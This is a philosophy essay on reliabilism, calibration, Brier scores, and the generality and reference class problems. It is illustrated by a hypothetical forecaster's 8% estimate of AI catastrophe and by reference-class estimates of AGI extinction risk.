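Tang reaches that conclusion directly. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days can announce 20% every morning without looking at the weather data, and will be calibrated. But 20% is not justified on a morning when the data point strongly to rain. Requiring calibration within many groups of questions at once would expose some forecasters like this one.

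### Matching the probability given the ground

*What is justified credence?* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives an example in which Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has seen that about nine in ten days like today were followed by sunshine, while Halim just likes the sun. Only Aafira's credence seems justified.

Tang explains such differences by the *ground* of a credence, meaning the experience, memory or other mental state it rests on. On Tang's account, a credence of *x* in a proposition is justified if and only if it meets two conditions:

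1. It rests on a ground, and the objective probability that the proposition is true, given that the credence rests on that ground, is approximately *x*.
2. The person has no more inclusive ground that would make this probability noticeably different from *x*.

Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, or how often the proposition would be true across many similar cases. The ground matters because the facts may be settled even when a person's evidence doesn't settle them. Suppose Jack tells the truth 60% of the time and lies otherwise. If he asserts something and we have no other evidence about it, a credence of 0.6 is justified, even if the matter was settled long ago.

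The second condition deals with ignored evidence. Someone who seems to see an elephant may have a high credence that it is there, but should lower it if they remember taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. The forecaster who ignores the weather data also fails this condition.

Pettigrew argues that this condition treats similar people differently. A fair die has landed on 2 or 3. One person learns this in a single statement, while another learns first that the number is below 4 and then that it is above 1. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, based only on the die being fair, and 0.5 is correct given everything they know. But the second person also has the intermediate ground that the number is 1, 2 or 3, which makes the probability one third, so that person fails Tang's condition while the first meets it. Pettigrew prefers to distinguish two kinds of justification.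 A credence is doxastically justified if it matches the probability given the ground it actually rests on, and propositionally justified if it matches the probability given everything the person has to go on.

Pettigrew argues that, after this repair, Tang's account and one built on Dunn's measure give the same verdicts. The argument depends on a narrow description of the process, which Pettigrew adapts from Comesaña: "producing a credence of *x* in this proposition on this ground". Such a process gives only one credence, so it is calibrated if the proposition is true in a share *x* of the nearby cases in which the person has that ground. Pettigrew takes that share to be roughly what Tang means by the objective probability given the ground.

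### Why anyone should want a match

Pettigrew also objects that neither account explains why people should care about justification. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who have any credence in the proposition. Tang doesn't explain why matching the objective probability is better than matching one of these.

A supporter of Dunn's measure might answer that calibrated processes tend to give people calibrated credences, which are valuable in themselves. Pettigrew thinks calibration is too easy to achieve to be valuable in itself, since giving 0.5 to every proposition and its negation guarantees it. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its negation is slightly miscalibrated, but seems better off than someone with a credence of 0.5 in each.

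Pettigrew starts instead from the value of accuracy, which means having high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods. On this account, a credence is justified if no other credence would have noticeably higher expected accuracy, calculated from the objective probabilities given the credence's ground. For any strictly proper measure of accuracy that varies smoothly with the credence, this leads back to Tang's standard. The Brier formula shows why. If *r* now stands for the objective probability given the ground, the expected score is best when *q* equals *r*.

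This approach also removes the objection that a process that rightly gives 0.6 can never score well. Its expected Brier score of 0.24 is worse than that of a process with better evidence, but no other credence on the same ground would have a better expected score. The approach uses the Brier score to compare credences on the same ground, so people are no longer penalized for answering hard questions.

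### The standard for a one-off event

If a world contained a single coin and someone tossed it only once, the actual frequency of heads would be 0 or 1, but a credence of 0.5 in heads could still be justified. Tang's hypothetical frequencies handle this case because they describe what would happen if someone tossed the coin many times.

It is harder to imagine repetitions of an event such as Darwin's birth in 1809, so Tang widens the comparison to other propositions. Suppose Ida gives a credence of 0.9 to the claim that Darwin was born in 1809, because her biology teacher said so. We can look at other claims about Darwin to which she gives 0.9 on the teacher's word. If about 90% of them are true, her credence may well be justified.

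Tang's account could apply to Rao in either of these ways. If we keep the proposition fixed, the standard for Rao's 8% is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, given the evidence and arguments Rao relied on. But that probability is what people dispute. A critic who thinks it is 1% and a supporter who thinks it is 8% will disagree about whether Rao's figure is justified, and the theory gives them no way to settle the matter. Pettigrew's narrow processes allow only this reading, because each concerns a single proposition.

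If we widen the comparison, we can use cases with known answers, such as other events to which Rao gave 8% after similar reasoning, but we then have to decide which reasoning counts as similar. Tang notes that Ida's process can also be described as believing a human being, believing a teacher, or believing this teacher when she hears a low-pitched voice, and each of these may have a different success rate. Tang acknowledges that this is the generality problem again and offers only a partial reply, because Tang's aim was to extend reliabilism to credences for people who already think the problem can be solved.

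### Average accuracy across similar worlds

In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), Beddor develops the idea of assessing starting credences and updating separately. He objects that on the accounts of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew, a person can break Bayesian rules and still have fully justified credences. The swollen-fingers example shows how this could happen on Dunn's measure. A doctor could give a patient in severe pain a 70% chance of a break because of the swelling, and a 10% chance of no break because of the swelling and the pain. Both figures come from calibrated processes, but they add up to 80% rather than 100%.

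Beddor measures the reliability of a starting credence by its average accuracy across worlds relevantly similar to the person's own. One measure of accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score. Suppose there are two such worlds, one rainy and one sunny. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the rainy world and 0.19 in the sunny one, for an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.2 averages 0.66, and a credence of 0.5 has the highest possible average, 0.75. In general, the most reliable credence equals the share of similar worlds in which the proposition is true.

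Beddor suggests that the threshold for justification is the best score the person can achieve on the topic, so a score of 0.75 may be enough if the person can't do better, even if it looks mediocre. He therefore accepts that people who can't follow a simple inference may have justified credences if they do the best they can, which Tang treated as an objection. Beddor adds that those credences still fall short of the reliabilist ideal.

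For credences that people revise after learning something, Beddor scores the whole updating process, using whatever credence it would produce in each similar world. Applying the same test as before would penalize learning. Suppose it rains in half the similar worlds, and the view through the window is right about the weather 90% of the time. Someone who looks out and sees what looks like rain should raise their credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9. But holding 0.9 in all the similar worlds, including those where it looks dry, would be less accurate on average than holding 0.5. If the person looks out in every world and adopts 0.9 when it looks rainy and 0.1 when it doesn't, their average accuracy is 0.91, compared with 0.75 for staying at 0.5.

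A process that gave 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood would do better still, but nobody could use it. Beddor counts a process as available only if it gives the same credences whenever the person learns the same thing. He proves that if the starting credences are as reliable as possible, the most reliable available process is Bayesian updating. He assumes that people learn only truths and always know what they have learned. If the starting credences are badly wrong, updating them can be very unreliable, even though the person expects it to work well.

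Rao's best starting credence in an AI catastrophe would be the share of relevantly similar worlds in which one happens. Beddor leaves open whether these are nearby worlds or worlds where conditions are normal, and people who disagree about the risk will probably also disagree about the share. An easier question, suggested by Beddor's threshold, is whether Rao used the best method available. Forecasting records can show that one method usually beats another, but an assessor would still have to assume that the ranking holds for a forecast about 2100.

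### Ranges instead of single numbers

Rao could avoid false precision by saying "somewhere between 5% and 12%". In *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, Tang asks whether reliabilists can make sense of such a credence. The main example is a box of balls, and we know only that between 80% and 90% of them are red. Some philosophers think our credence in drawing a red ball should be the whole range from 0.8 to 0.9.

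The measures of reliability don't extend easily to ranges of probabilities. The share of a process's propositions that are true is always a single number, so it can't equal a range. If the share only has to fall inside the range, a process that always answers "between 0% and 100%" is perfectly calibrated.

Brier scores have a similar problem. One proposal scores a range by whichever end is closer to the outcome. The range from 0.5 to 0.61 then beats a precise 0.6 whether or not the event happens, and the range from 0 to 1 gets a perfect score. Adding a penalty for width doesn't help. Before the penalty, the range from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.01 in either case, while a precise 0.5 scores 0.25, so the range always does better if the penalty is below 0.24 and always does worse if it is above. The person's evidence makes no difference, although it should decide which credence is appropriate. Tang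 also cites a more general result by Miriam Schoenfield implying that for any range of this kind, some precise credence is at least as accurate whatever happens.

Tang's own solution is to treat the range as indeterminacy, meaning there is no fact about which precise credence within it the person has. Such a state can be justified if the objective probability given the ground is indeterminate over the same range, which can happen when the ground doesn't settle which reference class to use. For example, knowing only that 80% to 90% of the balls are red gives us no reason to compare our case with boxes that are 80% red rather than 85% or 90%.

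Rao might be in a similar position if several reference classes seemed equally suitable and their frequencies ranged from 5% to 12%. But the evidence about the box also sets the limits of the range, because it rules out boxes that are 50% red. Rao's evidence doesn't clearly rule out reference classes with frequencies of 0.1% or 50%, and a range wide enough to include them would be of little use to a policymaker.

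## The generality problem for a single forecast

Calibration and the Brier score can both measure how well a process performs, but someone first has to decide which forecasts belong to it. Goldman noticed this difficulty in the 1979 paper that introduced his theory. He wrote that people can specify a process broadly or narrowly, and that its reliability depends partly on that choice. It seemed to him that people ordinarily think in broad types, but he could not say exactly which ones.

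### Smith and the maple tree

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the standard statement of the problem. In its example, Smith has good eyesight and can recognise common trees. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple nearby and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, and a reliabilist would like to explain this by saying that a reliable process produced it.

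The process that actually took place was a series of events. Light from the tree entered Smith's eyes, signals passed through her brain, and she formed the belief. That series is a token, so only its types can be reliable, and it has many types, including:

- forming a belief by sight;
- identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves;
- judging that a maple is nearby from a visual experience typical of maple leaves;
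- identifying the species of a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction.

Smith sees the tree through a window, which is a transparent solid obstruction, so her glance counts as an attempt to identify a tree behind a solid obstruction, and such attempts usually fail. It also counts as sight, which is fairly reliable, and as judging from a typical maple-leaf experience, which is much more reliable. Her belief therefore looks unjustified, fairly well justified or very well justified, depending on the description.

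The relevant type is the one whose reliability determines whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism has no implications about any particular belief until reliabilists identify that type. They add that philosophers often overlook this and say what reliabilism implies about a case after describing the process in just one way.

Some process types are reliable for reasons unrelated to how well anyone reasoned. *The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson 2012) gives the example of someone who reads in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is the president, and believes it. Believing what newspapers print is a reliable process, but believing what *The Onion* prints is very unreliable. Coming to believe that Obama is the president was also very reliable in 2012, simply because he was the president.

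### Three conditions on a solution

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. One is that it must be principled, meaning that a general rule picks out the relevant type. Without a rule, a reliabilist can decide whether a belief is justified and then choose a type that gives that verdict. They compare this to the claim that horses win races by being "the suitable type of horse". If people decide what counts as suitable only after seeing which horse won, the claim doesn't explain why horses win. The rule can be vague and can vary with context, but it must identify a type whenever there is a fact about whether the belief is justified.

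The rule must also have plausible implications about which beliefs are justified. Grouping together all beliefs formed on the same day of the week is a perfectly general rule, but nobody thinks a belief Smith formed on a Wednesday is better justified if people tend to be right on Wednesdays.

Finally, the solution must keep to the spirit of reliabilism, so it cannot rely on some other standard of good reasoning. Conee and Feldman imagine a theory with only two relevant types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". Its verdicts might well be right, but they would depend entirely on whether the evidence was adequate, so the theory would be evidentialism stated in reliabilist terms. Similarly, an assessor who graded Rao by the success rate of "well-reasoned forecasts" would already have decided that Rao reasoned well.

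### Rao's record

Suppose Rao has made 400 forecasts on questions that now have answers.

| Subject | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 300 | 0.15 |
| AI progress | 75 | 0.28 |
| Rare events | 25 | 0.04 |
| All | 400 | about 0.17 |

The overall score is (300 × 0.15 + 75 × 0.28 + 25 × 0.04) / 400 = 0.1675. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so Rao did better than that overall and on geopolitics, but worse on AI progress.

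Rao's score on rare events is the lowest of all, but mostly because such questions are easy to score well on. If one of the 25 events happened, a forecaster who said 4% each time would have scored 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038, slightly better than Rao. Nobody could have known beforehand that 4% was the right figure, but a forecaster who called all 25 events impossible would have scored 0.04, the same as Rao, without doing any work.

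Rao's 8% is a forecast about both AI and a rare event. It also has something in common with the geopolitical forecasts, because one of its steps depends partly on whether governments would notice a problem and act in time. A supporter could therefore cite the 0.15 and call Rao a good forecaster, a critic could cite the 0.28 and call Rao a bad one, and a third person could look at the rare events and find Rao ordinary. All three would be reporting the record correctly. Sorting the 400 forecasts by method could give other scores, for example by separating those that Rao reached by multiplying conditional steps.

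### Types that are too broad

In 1985 Feldman described two ways in which a choice of type can go wrong, and Alston quotes his account at length in *How to Think about Reliability* (1995). One of them, which Feldman called the No-Distinction Problem, arises when a type is so broad that it includes both well-justified and badly justified beliefs. If the relevant type for every inference were "inferring", all conclusions would be equally justified, whether they came from a valid proof or an unsupported inference.

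More specific everyday types can have the same fault. In Conee and Feldman's example, someone who takes a brief and hasty look can see that there is a tree in the back yard, but not exactly how many leaves it has. A single success rate for hasty looks would be too low for the first belief and too high for the second.

Rao's overall score of 0.17 has this fault. It would be the same for a forecast about an election Rao had studied for weeks and for a guess about AI Rao made in a minute. It would also be the same if Rao had picked 8% at random, because that would still be one of Rao's forecasts.

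### Types that are too narrow

An assessor could respond by looking for forecasts more like the 8% forecast. Because it concerns a rare event involving AI, the obvious type is Rao's forecasts about such events. But none of the 400 fits that description, so the type would contain only the forecast being assessed.

If a process type has only one member and its reliability is its actual success rate, then it is completely reliable if the belief it produces is true and completely unreliable if that belief is false. If every relevant type were this narrow, all true beliefs would be justified, even lucky guesses, and all false ones would be unjustified. Feldman called this the Single Case Problem.

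Rao's forecast, taken alone, will score 0.0064 if no catastrophe happens by 2100 and 0.8464 if one does. By the standard of beating 0.25, the same reasoning will count as excellent in the first case and terrible in the second. The assessor set out to judge the process because a single outcome shows so little, but has ended up judging by the outcome. With this type, the assessor also can't distinguish Rao from someone who chose 8% because eight is a lucky number, since both will get the same score whatever happens.

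Broader types reduce the effect of the outcome but do not remove it. The next table adds the 8% forecast to each group it could belong to and shows the group's average score for either outcome.

| Type | Forecasts, including the 8% | Score if no catastrophe | Score if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| This forecast alone | 1 | 0.0064 | 0.8464 |
| Rao's forecasts about rare events | 26 | 0.039 | 0.071 |
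| Rao's forecasts about AI | 76 | 0.276 | 0.287 |
| All Rao's forecasts | 401 | 0.167 | 0.169 |

The gap between the last two columns is 0.84 divided by the number of forecasts. In the largest group the outcome barely matters, but that group is also the least informative about this particular piece of reasoning.

Describing a process more narrowly can also make a belief look better justified, even though the belief hasn't changed. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The process behind the belief could be described as visual perception, visual perception in favourable conditions, or visual perception in favourable conditions at this very place and time. The belief is moderately justified under the first description, highly justified under the second, and impeccably justified under the third, assuming that a process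 of the third type produces only this one true belief.

### Reliability as a disposition

The Single Case Problem depends on the assumption that reliability is an actual success rate. Like Dunn, Alston rejects this assumption. He asks whether a process *would* produce mostly true beliefs in a suitable range of cases. A thermometer can be reliable before anyone has used it, and one success does not make a type of process perfectly reliable, even if the process never happens again.

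Alston says that a suitable range contains enough cases, varies them enough to rule out other explanations of the results, and covers the sort of situations people typically encounter. A thermometer can therefore be reliable even if it would give a wrong reading on the sun.

This reply answers Feldman's argument as he stated it, because the outcome in 2100 no longer determines how good Rao's reasoning was. But the assessor now faces the same choice as with Tang's account. If the other cases are different ways this century could go, the grade depends on the disputed probability. If they are other questions, the reasoning has to change with them, since Rao's four steps would be no use for forecasting an earthquake. The assessor would then be grading a broader type and would need a reason for choosing it.

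Alston warns against confusing whether something is reliable with whether anyone can find out. Rao's exact way of reasoning may well have a degree of reliability that nobody can discover. But a government deciding whether to act on the 8% forecast needs a measure of reliability that someone can work out.

Considering possible cases does not help with every narrow type either. Conee and Feldman point out that some types are so specific that they can lead to only one belief. If that belief is a mathematical truth, it is true in every possible case, so the type is perfectly reliable however bad the reasoning was. Goldman's Nelson, who reached a mathematical truth through utter confusion, would then have a justified belief. Conee and Feldman add that reliabilists would face the same problem if they tried to attribute reliability to the token itself instead of to a type.

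### Conclusions drawn from detailed evidence

A type of intermediate breadth might avoid both of Feldman's problems. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argues that there is no such type for beliefs that people infer from a large and detailed body of evidence, as historians, scientists and forecasters often do.

In his example, a historian called Richard wants to know whether King Alberich of Theusia freed the Mythrian slaves. He has four pieces of evidence:

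- A careful chronicler reports that the slaves were freed at about that time and moved to a region called Dorn.
- Coins and pottery from Dorn, dating from just after Alberich's reign, carry the words "We thank Alberich".
- Another chronicler complains that Alberich gave away the kingdom's most valuable commodities.
- A pamphlet from the period refers to Mythrians as commodities.

Richard concludes that Alberich freed the slaves, and he is right.

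But an assassin's crossbow bolt had once missed Alberich by millimetres. If it had hit him, the slaves would have revolted and escaped to Dorn. Richard would then have found a tomb inscription saying that Alberich's purpose in life was to free the Mythrians, some monuments in Dorn celebrating their freedom, and a report that they gained it around that time. He would have drawn the same conclusion from this weaker evidence, and he would have been wrong.

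If we describe Richard's process in general terms, such as "inferring the best explanation from manuscripts and archaeological finds", the description covers both cases. His belief then gets the same grade in both, although the evidence is excellent in one and only moderately good in the other. If we list the four items instead, the process type can occur in very few circumstances, because slightly different events would have left different traces. Baker-Hytch thinks it makes no sense to call such a type reliable or unreliable. He compares doing so to judging how reliably a car starts when it has just had a full check-up and is in a garage kept between 18 and 22 degrees.

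Rao's forecast fits this pattern. The description "multiplying the probabilities of conditional steps" covers both Rao's work and that of someone who made up four figures on the spot, while "multiplying 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, then adding three percentage points after hearing about deliberate misuse" probably covers only Rao's.

But Baker-Hytch is too quick to say that if we mention one item of evidence, we have no good reason to leave out the others. We could describe the evidence by kind, as "several independent records, one of which thanks the person by name". Many historical inferences would fit this description, but Richard's weaker case would not. Rao's process could similarly be described as "multiplying conditional steps and then correcting the result after criticism from other forecasters". So types of intermediate breadth seem to exist, but reliabilists still need a rule for selecting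 them. The obvious rule, to mention whatever makes the evidence strong, would break the third of Conee and Feldman's conditions.

### Which period counts

A type can also be more reliable at some times than at others. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of storm forecasting. Forecasters are right about storms more often now that they have better instruments, but if climate change makes the weather more erratic, they may be right less often in future. Whether storm forecasting is reliable today depends on which years we count, and reliabilists have rarely said which years should count. Frise calls this the temporality problem.

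Rao's record could contain a similar change. Suppose Rao's first 40 forecasts about AI progress had an average score of 0.35, and the 35 since then have averaged 0.20. The average for all 75 is still 0.28. Frise considers five ways to choose the period for beliefs that are true or false. The table adapts them to Brier scores and shows whether Rao's AI forecasts are better than 0.25 under each.

| Frise's name | What has to be good enough | Rao's AI forecasts |
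|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The record so far, at every moment from the first use onwards | Fail, because the early average was 0.35 |
| Opportune | The record up to one special date, such as the last use ever | Unknown if the date is in the future |
| Period | The record within one fixed stretch of time | Depends on the stretch |
| Historical | The record up to now | Fail, at 0.28 |
| Proximate | The record around now | Pass, at 0.20 |

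The last of these suits short-range forecasts better than it suits the 8%, though most people would probably choose it because a forecaster who has improved deserves credit for it. Rao's recent scores come from questions that resolved within a few years, while the 8% depends on what happens over the rest of the century. Alston accepts that technology can change which situations are typical. Rao supposes in the first step that AI systems will outperform people at most strategically important work, and a method that works well today may not work in such a world.

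Frise objects to all five options. One objection is that if a process is close to the threshold for reliability, a single result can decide whether every belief it produces is justified. That result may come from the belief we are judging, so the belief's truth would help to justify it. For example, if the pass mark for Rao's forecasts about rare events were 0.05, the group of 26 would pass with 0.039 if no catastrophe occurred and fail with 0.071 if one did. The outcome would again settle the grade, even though the type has 26 members. This is less of a worry if assessors report scores instead of passes and fails, because one result then changes the grade of a large group only slightly.

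A different objection applies to any period that includes the future. Frise imagines that most people will one day live in machines that simulate a pleasant reality, so that perception eventually produces more false beliefs than true ones. If perception has to be reliable over its whole history to justify beliefs, anyone who is sure that it justifies them now could infer that people will never live this way. But nobody can learn about future technology just by thinking about justification. It would be just as strange to start from being sure that Rao reasoned well today and infer that Rao's method will keep working.

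Frise argues that the temporality problem is separate from the generality problem. Someone who decides that the relevant type is "forecasting storms from instrument readings" still has to choose the years over which to measure its reliability, and choosing the years does not determine the type. We could write the dates into the type, as in "visual experience between the years 2000 and 2034". But part of reliabilism's appeal was that it seemed to rely on familiar types such as perception and memory, and types with dates in them are much stranger.

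### Where the process begins

Weatherson points out that a reliabilist has to choose a token process before choosing its type, because several processes of different lengths can end in the same belief. He compares this to a trip from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. The traveller's last step completes the walk from the subway station, the journey from the airport and the whole trip from Michigan. If the traveller is good at finding the way around Manhattan on foot but bad at getting to airports on time, the walk is a reliable process and the whole trip is not. Weatherson thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the arrival itself resulted from a reliable process.

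Rao's 8% is also the result of several processes, depending on where we start. The shortest is the revision from 5% to 8% after the discussion with other forecasters. A longer one starts with Rao dividing the event into steps, and the longest starts with the history of disasters. Rao might be very good at revising estimates after criticism but poor at producing the original ones. The 8% would then come from a reliable process if we start at the discussion, but perhaps from an unreliable one if we start earlier.

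In some cases we can remove the conflict by describing the last stage more fully. Weatherson imagines someone who believes an astrologer's prediction that Napoleon Bonaparte will win a US presidential election in 2013, and deduces that there will be an election that year. Deducing obvious consequences from one's beliefs is usually reliable, but deducing them from beliefs that an unreliable process produced is not. The last stage is as unreliable as the whole process if we describe it in the second way. We could likewise describe Rao's revision as "correcting an estimate that came from poor guesses".

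Weatherson doubts that this will work in every case. Suppose a woman trusts a reliable device without knowing that it is reliable. She reads its display, believes what it says, and concludes that the device was accurate this time. Reading the display, believing a reliable device, and drawing an obvious conclusion from the resulting beliefs are all reliable processes. Yet together they amount to checking a device by trusting it, which is not a reliable way to check anything. Her conclusion seems justified when judged by the last stage alone and unjustified when judged by the whole process. To avoid the contradiction, a reliabilist would have to find a natural description of the last stage that makes it unreliable, although it is just a deduction from reliably formed beliefs.

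A forecaster could make the same mistake by adopting a colleague's probabilities on trust and then using those same probabilities to score the colleague. The colleague would have a perfect record no matter how poor the forecasts were.

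## Reference classes of events and types of reasoning process

An assessor who grades a forecast has to decide which other forecasts it resembles. The forecaster has usually already made a similar decision about which past events resemble the one being forecast. Those events form a *reference class*, which people use to estimate the probability of the new event. Rao started with a class of wars, pandemics and industrial accidents.

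A reference class contains events, while a process type contains episodes of reasoning. Choosing one is easy to confuse with choosing the other because both involve looking up how similar cases turned out.

| | Reference class | Process type |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The forecaster | The assessor |
| What it contains | Events, such as past wars | Episodes of reasoning, such as past forecasts about wars |
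| What people measure | How often the outcome happened | How accurate the forecasts were |
| What they learn | A probability for the new event | A grade for the new forecast |

Two forecasters can use the same reference class but reason very differently. Suppose both are judging whether a new dam will go over budget by comparing it with 100 earlier dams, 70 of which did. One looks up all 100 and says 70%. The other remembers three scandals from the news, assumes the remaining dams were much the same, and says 95%. An assessor might classify the first forecast as "counting the whole record" and the second as "generalising from memorable cases", two types of process that probably have very different scores.

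A single method can also draw on unrelated reference classes. Someone might forecast an election by counting how often governments have won re-election during a recession, then adjusting the figure because this year's opposition is divided. The same person might estimate the risk of human extinction by counting how often mammal species die out, then adjusting for human technology. The classes have no members in common, but both forecasts are tokens of "finding a frequency and adjusting it".

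The choices are still connected, because people can reason well or badly when they pick a reference class. Höltgen treats this choice as part of the prediction method. In one of his examples, doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they grouped her with other women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who used other categories could have given her a different number.

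Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe a much worse choice of reference class. At a social club in Washington, a white woman ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the club, to fetch her coat. Most attendants but few members were Black, and every attendant wore a uniform. An assessor could describe her process as "guessing people's jobs from their race and ignoring their clothes". Her choice of reference class therefore affects which process types her reasoning belongs to.

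### Reichenbach's problem

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard statement of the reference class problem in 1949. To find the probability of a single event, we have to place it in a class, but every event fits into many classes, which give different probabilities. He recommended the narrowest class for which we have reliable figures. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* illustrates the rule with a neighbour's dachshund, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, we can give Flint a 5% chance of having them, unless we have a reliable figure for dachshunds, in which case we should use that.

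The rule gives no answer when classes overlap and neither is narrower than the other. Suppose 60% of small-breed dogs live for at least twelve years, but only 40% of boarhounds do. A dachshund is both, and we have no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach would have us make no judgement here. Thorn thinks we can reasonably put the probability that a dachshund lives that long somewhere between 40% and 60% if we know no other relevant frequencies.

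The rule can also favour absurd classes. One class narrower than "dachshunds" consists of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. Hardly any of its members reach twelve, but we can't infer anything about Flint from that. The narrowest class contains only Flint, so its frequency must be 0 or 1. This is Feldman's Single Case Problem in another setting.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg dealt with one-member classes by letting a narrow class override a broad one only when their figures conflict. If 25% of Californians have a degree, and we know only that the share among southern Californians is between 10% and 40%, we can keep using 25%. We know only that the frequency in the class containing just Flint is from 0 to 1, so that class never overrides a broader one. Thorn argues that Kyburg's rule and its main rivals are too permissive, because they allow some inferences that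 figures for narrower classes ought to block.

Choosing one class can also mean missing what several classes imply together. Roth and Tolbert discuss a version of an old puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Together, however, the figures imply that he paid, because otherwise the nine other Scouts and the two other Canadians would all have paid, making eleven.

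Roth and Tolbert use the case to show that we can have no basis for preferring one class to another, but the counts determine the answer. Nine of the ten people who paid were Scouts, so at least one of the two Canadians who paid was a Scout, and that must have been Alfred. The right answer is therefore 0%, which is outside the range of answers given by the three classes.

### Hájek's extension to other theories of probability

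Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within a class. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main theories also face it. The classical theory defines probability as a share of equally possible cases, so the probability depends on how we divide up the cases. Logical theories define it as the support that evidence gives to a claim, so it depends on which evidence we use. Propensity theories define it as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features we count as part of the set-up.

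Subjectivists can avoid the reference class problem if they require only that credences be coherent. But people can't work out what to expect from coherence alone, and if subjectivists also require credences to match known frequencies, they need to say which frequencies. Hájek calls the versions of subjectivism that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide our beliefs and actions.

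Hájek then separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what an event's probability is when different reference classes give different numbers. He thinks we can dissolve it by treating every probability as conditional. Flint's chance of reaching twelve is 60% given that he is a small-breed dog and 40% given that he is a boarhound, and these statements don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this leaves the epistemological problem of which number we should rely on when we decide what to expect.

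Thorn is less pessimistic. He complains that people who call the problem decisive usually only describe it, and that Hájek's scepticism depends on peculiarities of Reichenbach's account. A better rule may well settle many everyday cases like Flint's, but applying it would still require figures for classes that resemble the event, which are hard to find for an AI catastrophe.

### Whether the generality problem is an instance

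The generality problem is arguably just the reference class problem applied to beliefs. Reichenbach placed an event in many classes with different frequencies, and Conee and Feldman place Smith's glance at the maple in endlessly many types that differ widely in reliability. The parallel is exact if we treat "Smith's belief is true" as the event. The reliability of a process type is then the frequency of true beliefs in the class of beliefs it produces, so choosing the relevant type means choosing a reference class for that event.

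The difficulty about dachshunds also arises in Rao's record. The 8% forecast belongs with Rao's forecasts about AI, which have an average score of 0.28, and with those about rare events, which have an average score of 0.04. Neither group contains the other, and Rao has no scored forecasts that belong to both. Reichenbach would advise giving no grade. A grade of between 0.04 and 0.28 would fit both an excellent forecaster and one who does worse than saying 50% every time.

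But the two choices have different purposes. We pick a reference class to get the best estimate of whether an event will happen, and any known fact may help. Suppose Tom concludes from a coin toss that a certain village has a railway station, and we have a good map that shows one. To estimate whether Tom's belief is true, we should class it with other claims that match good maps, nearly all of which are true. But his belief is still unjustified, because he based it on the coin toss. When we grade his reasoning, we can consider only types that describe how he formed the belief.

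People choosing a reference class can also decline to make an estimate, as Reichenbach could when asked how long Flint will live. A reliabilist has to evaluate Smith's belief, because it is clearly justified and the theory should account for that.

Hájek's way of dissolving the metaphysical problem doesn't help reliabilists much either. They could say that Smith's belief is justified relative to "identifying a tree by its leaves" and unjustified relative to "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction". But Goldman meant his theory to determine whether a belief is justified, not to give a different verdict for each description of the process.

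The generality problem is therefore best understood as a reference class problem with the extra condition that the class must reflect how the person reasoned. Even with a solution to Reichenbach's problem, reliabilists would still have to determine which facts count as part of the reasoning. Rao could also know the relevant type of reasoning process for the forecast without knowing which disasters to count.

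### Reference classes for extinction caused by AI

The choice of events can change an estimate greatly. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses six reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people across a wide range of tasks. Five of them give figures for the chance of human extinction within fifty years.

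| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
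| Existing AI systems | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.06% |

The means are weighted. One of the figures for existing AI systems must be wrong, since the mean is higher than the maximum. The maximum is the same as the one he gives for ten years, so he may have copied it by mistake.

Each class involves further choices. In the first, Freitas-Groff notes that about half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If the class is "arrivals of humans", the figure is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he found no evidence that the others had caused extinctions, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. He included all three figures, although they come from the same extinctions. He also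 had to decide how much damage an AI would do in fifty years. He gave half the weight to the assumption that it would act as slowly as a new species, and half to the assumption that faster computation would let it have its full effect in that time.

The estimates from inventions depend on how we count. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that extinction is impossible, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting point that works like having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

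0.5 / (*n* + 1)

This gives, from the same history, 5% if we group the inventions into nine broad categories and about 0.6% if we count about 80 inventions separately.

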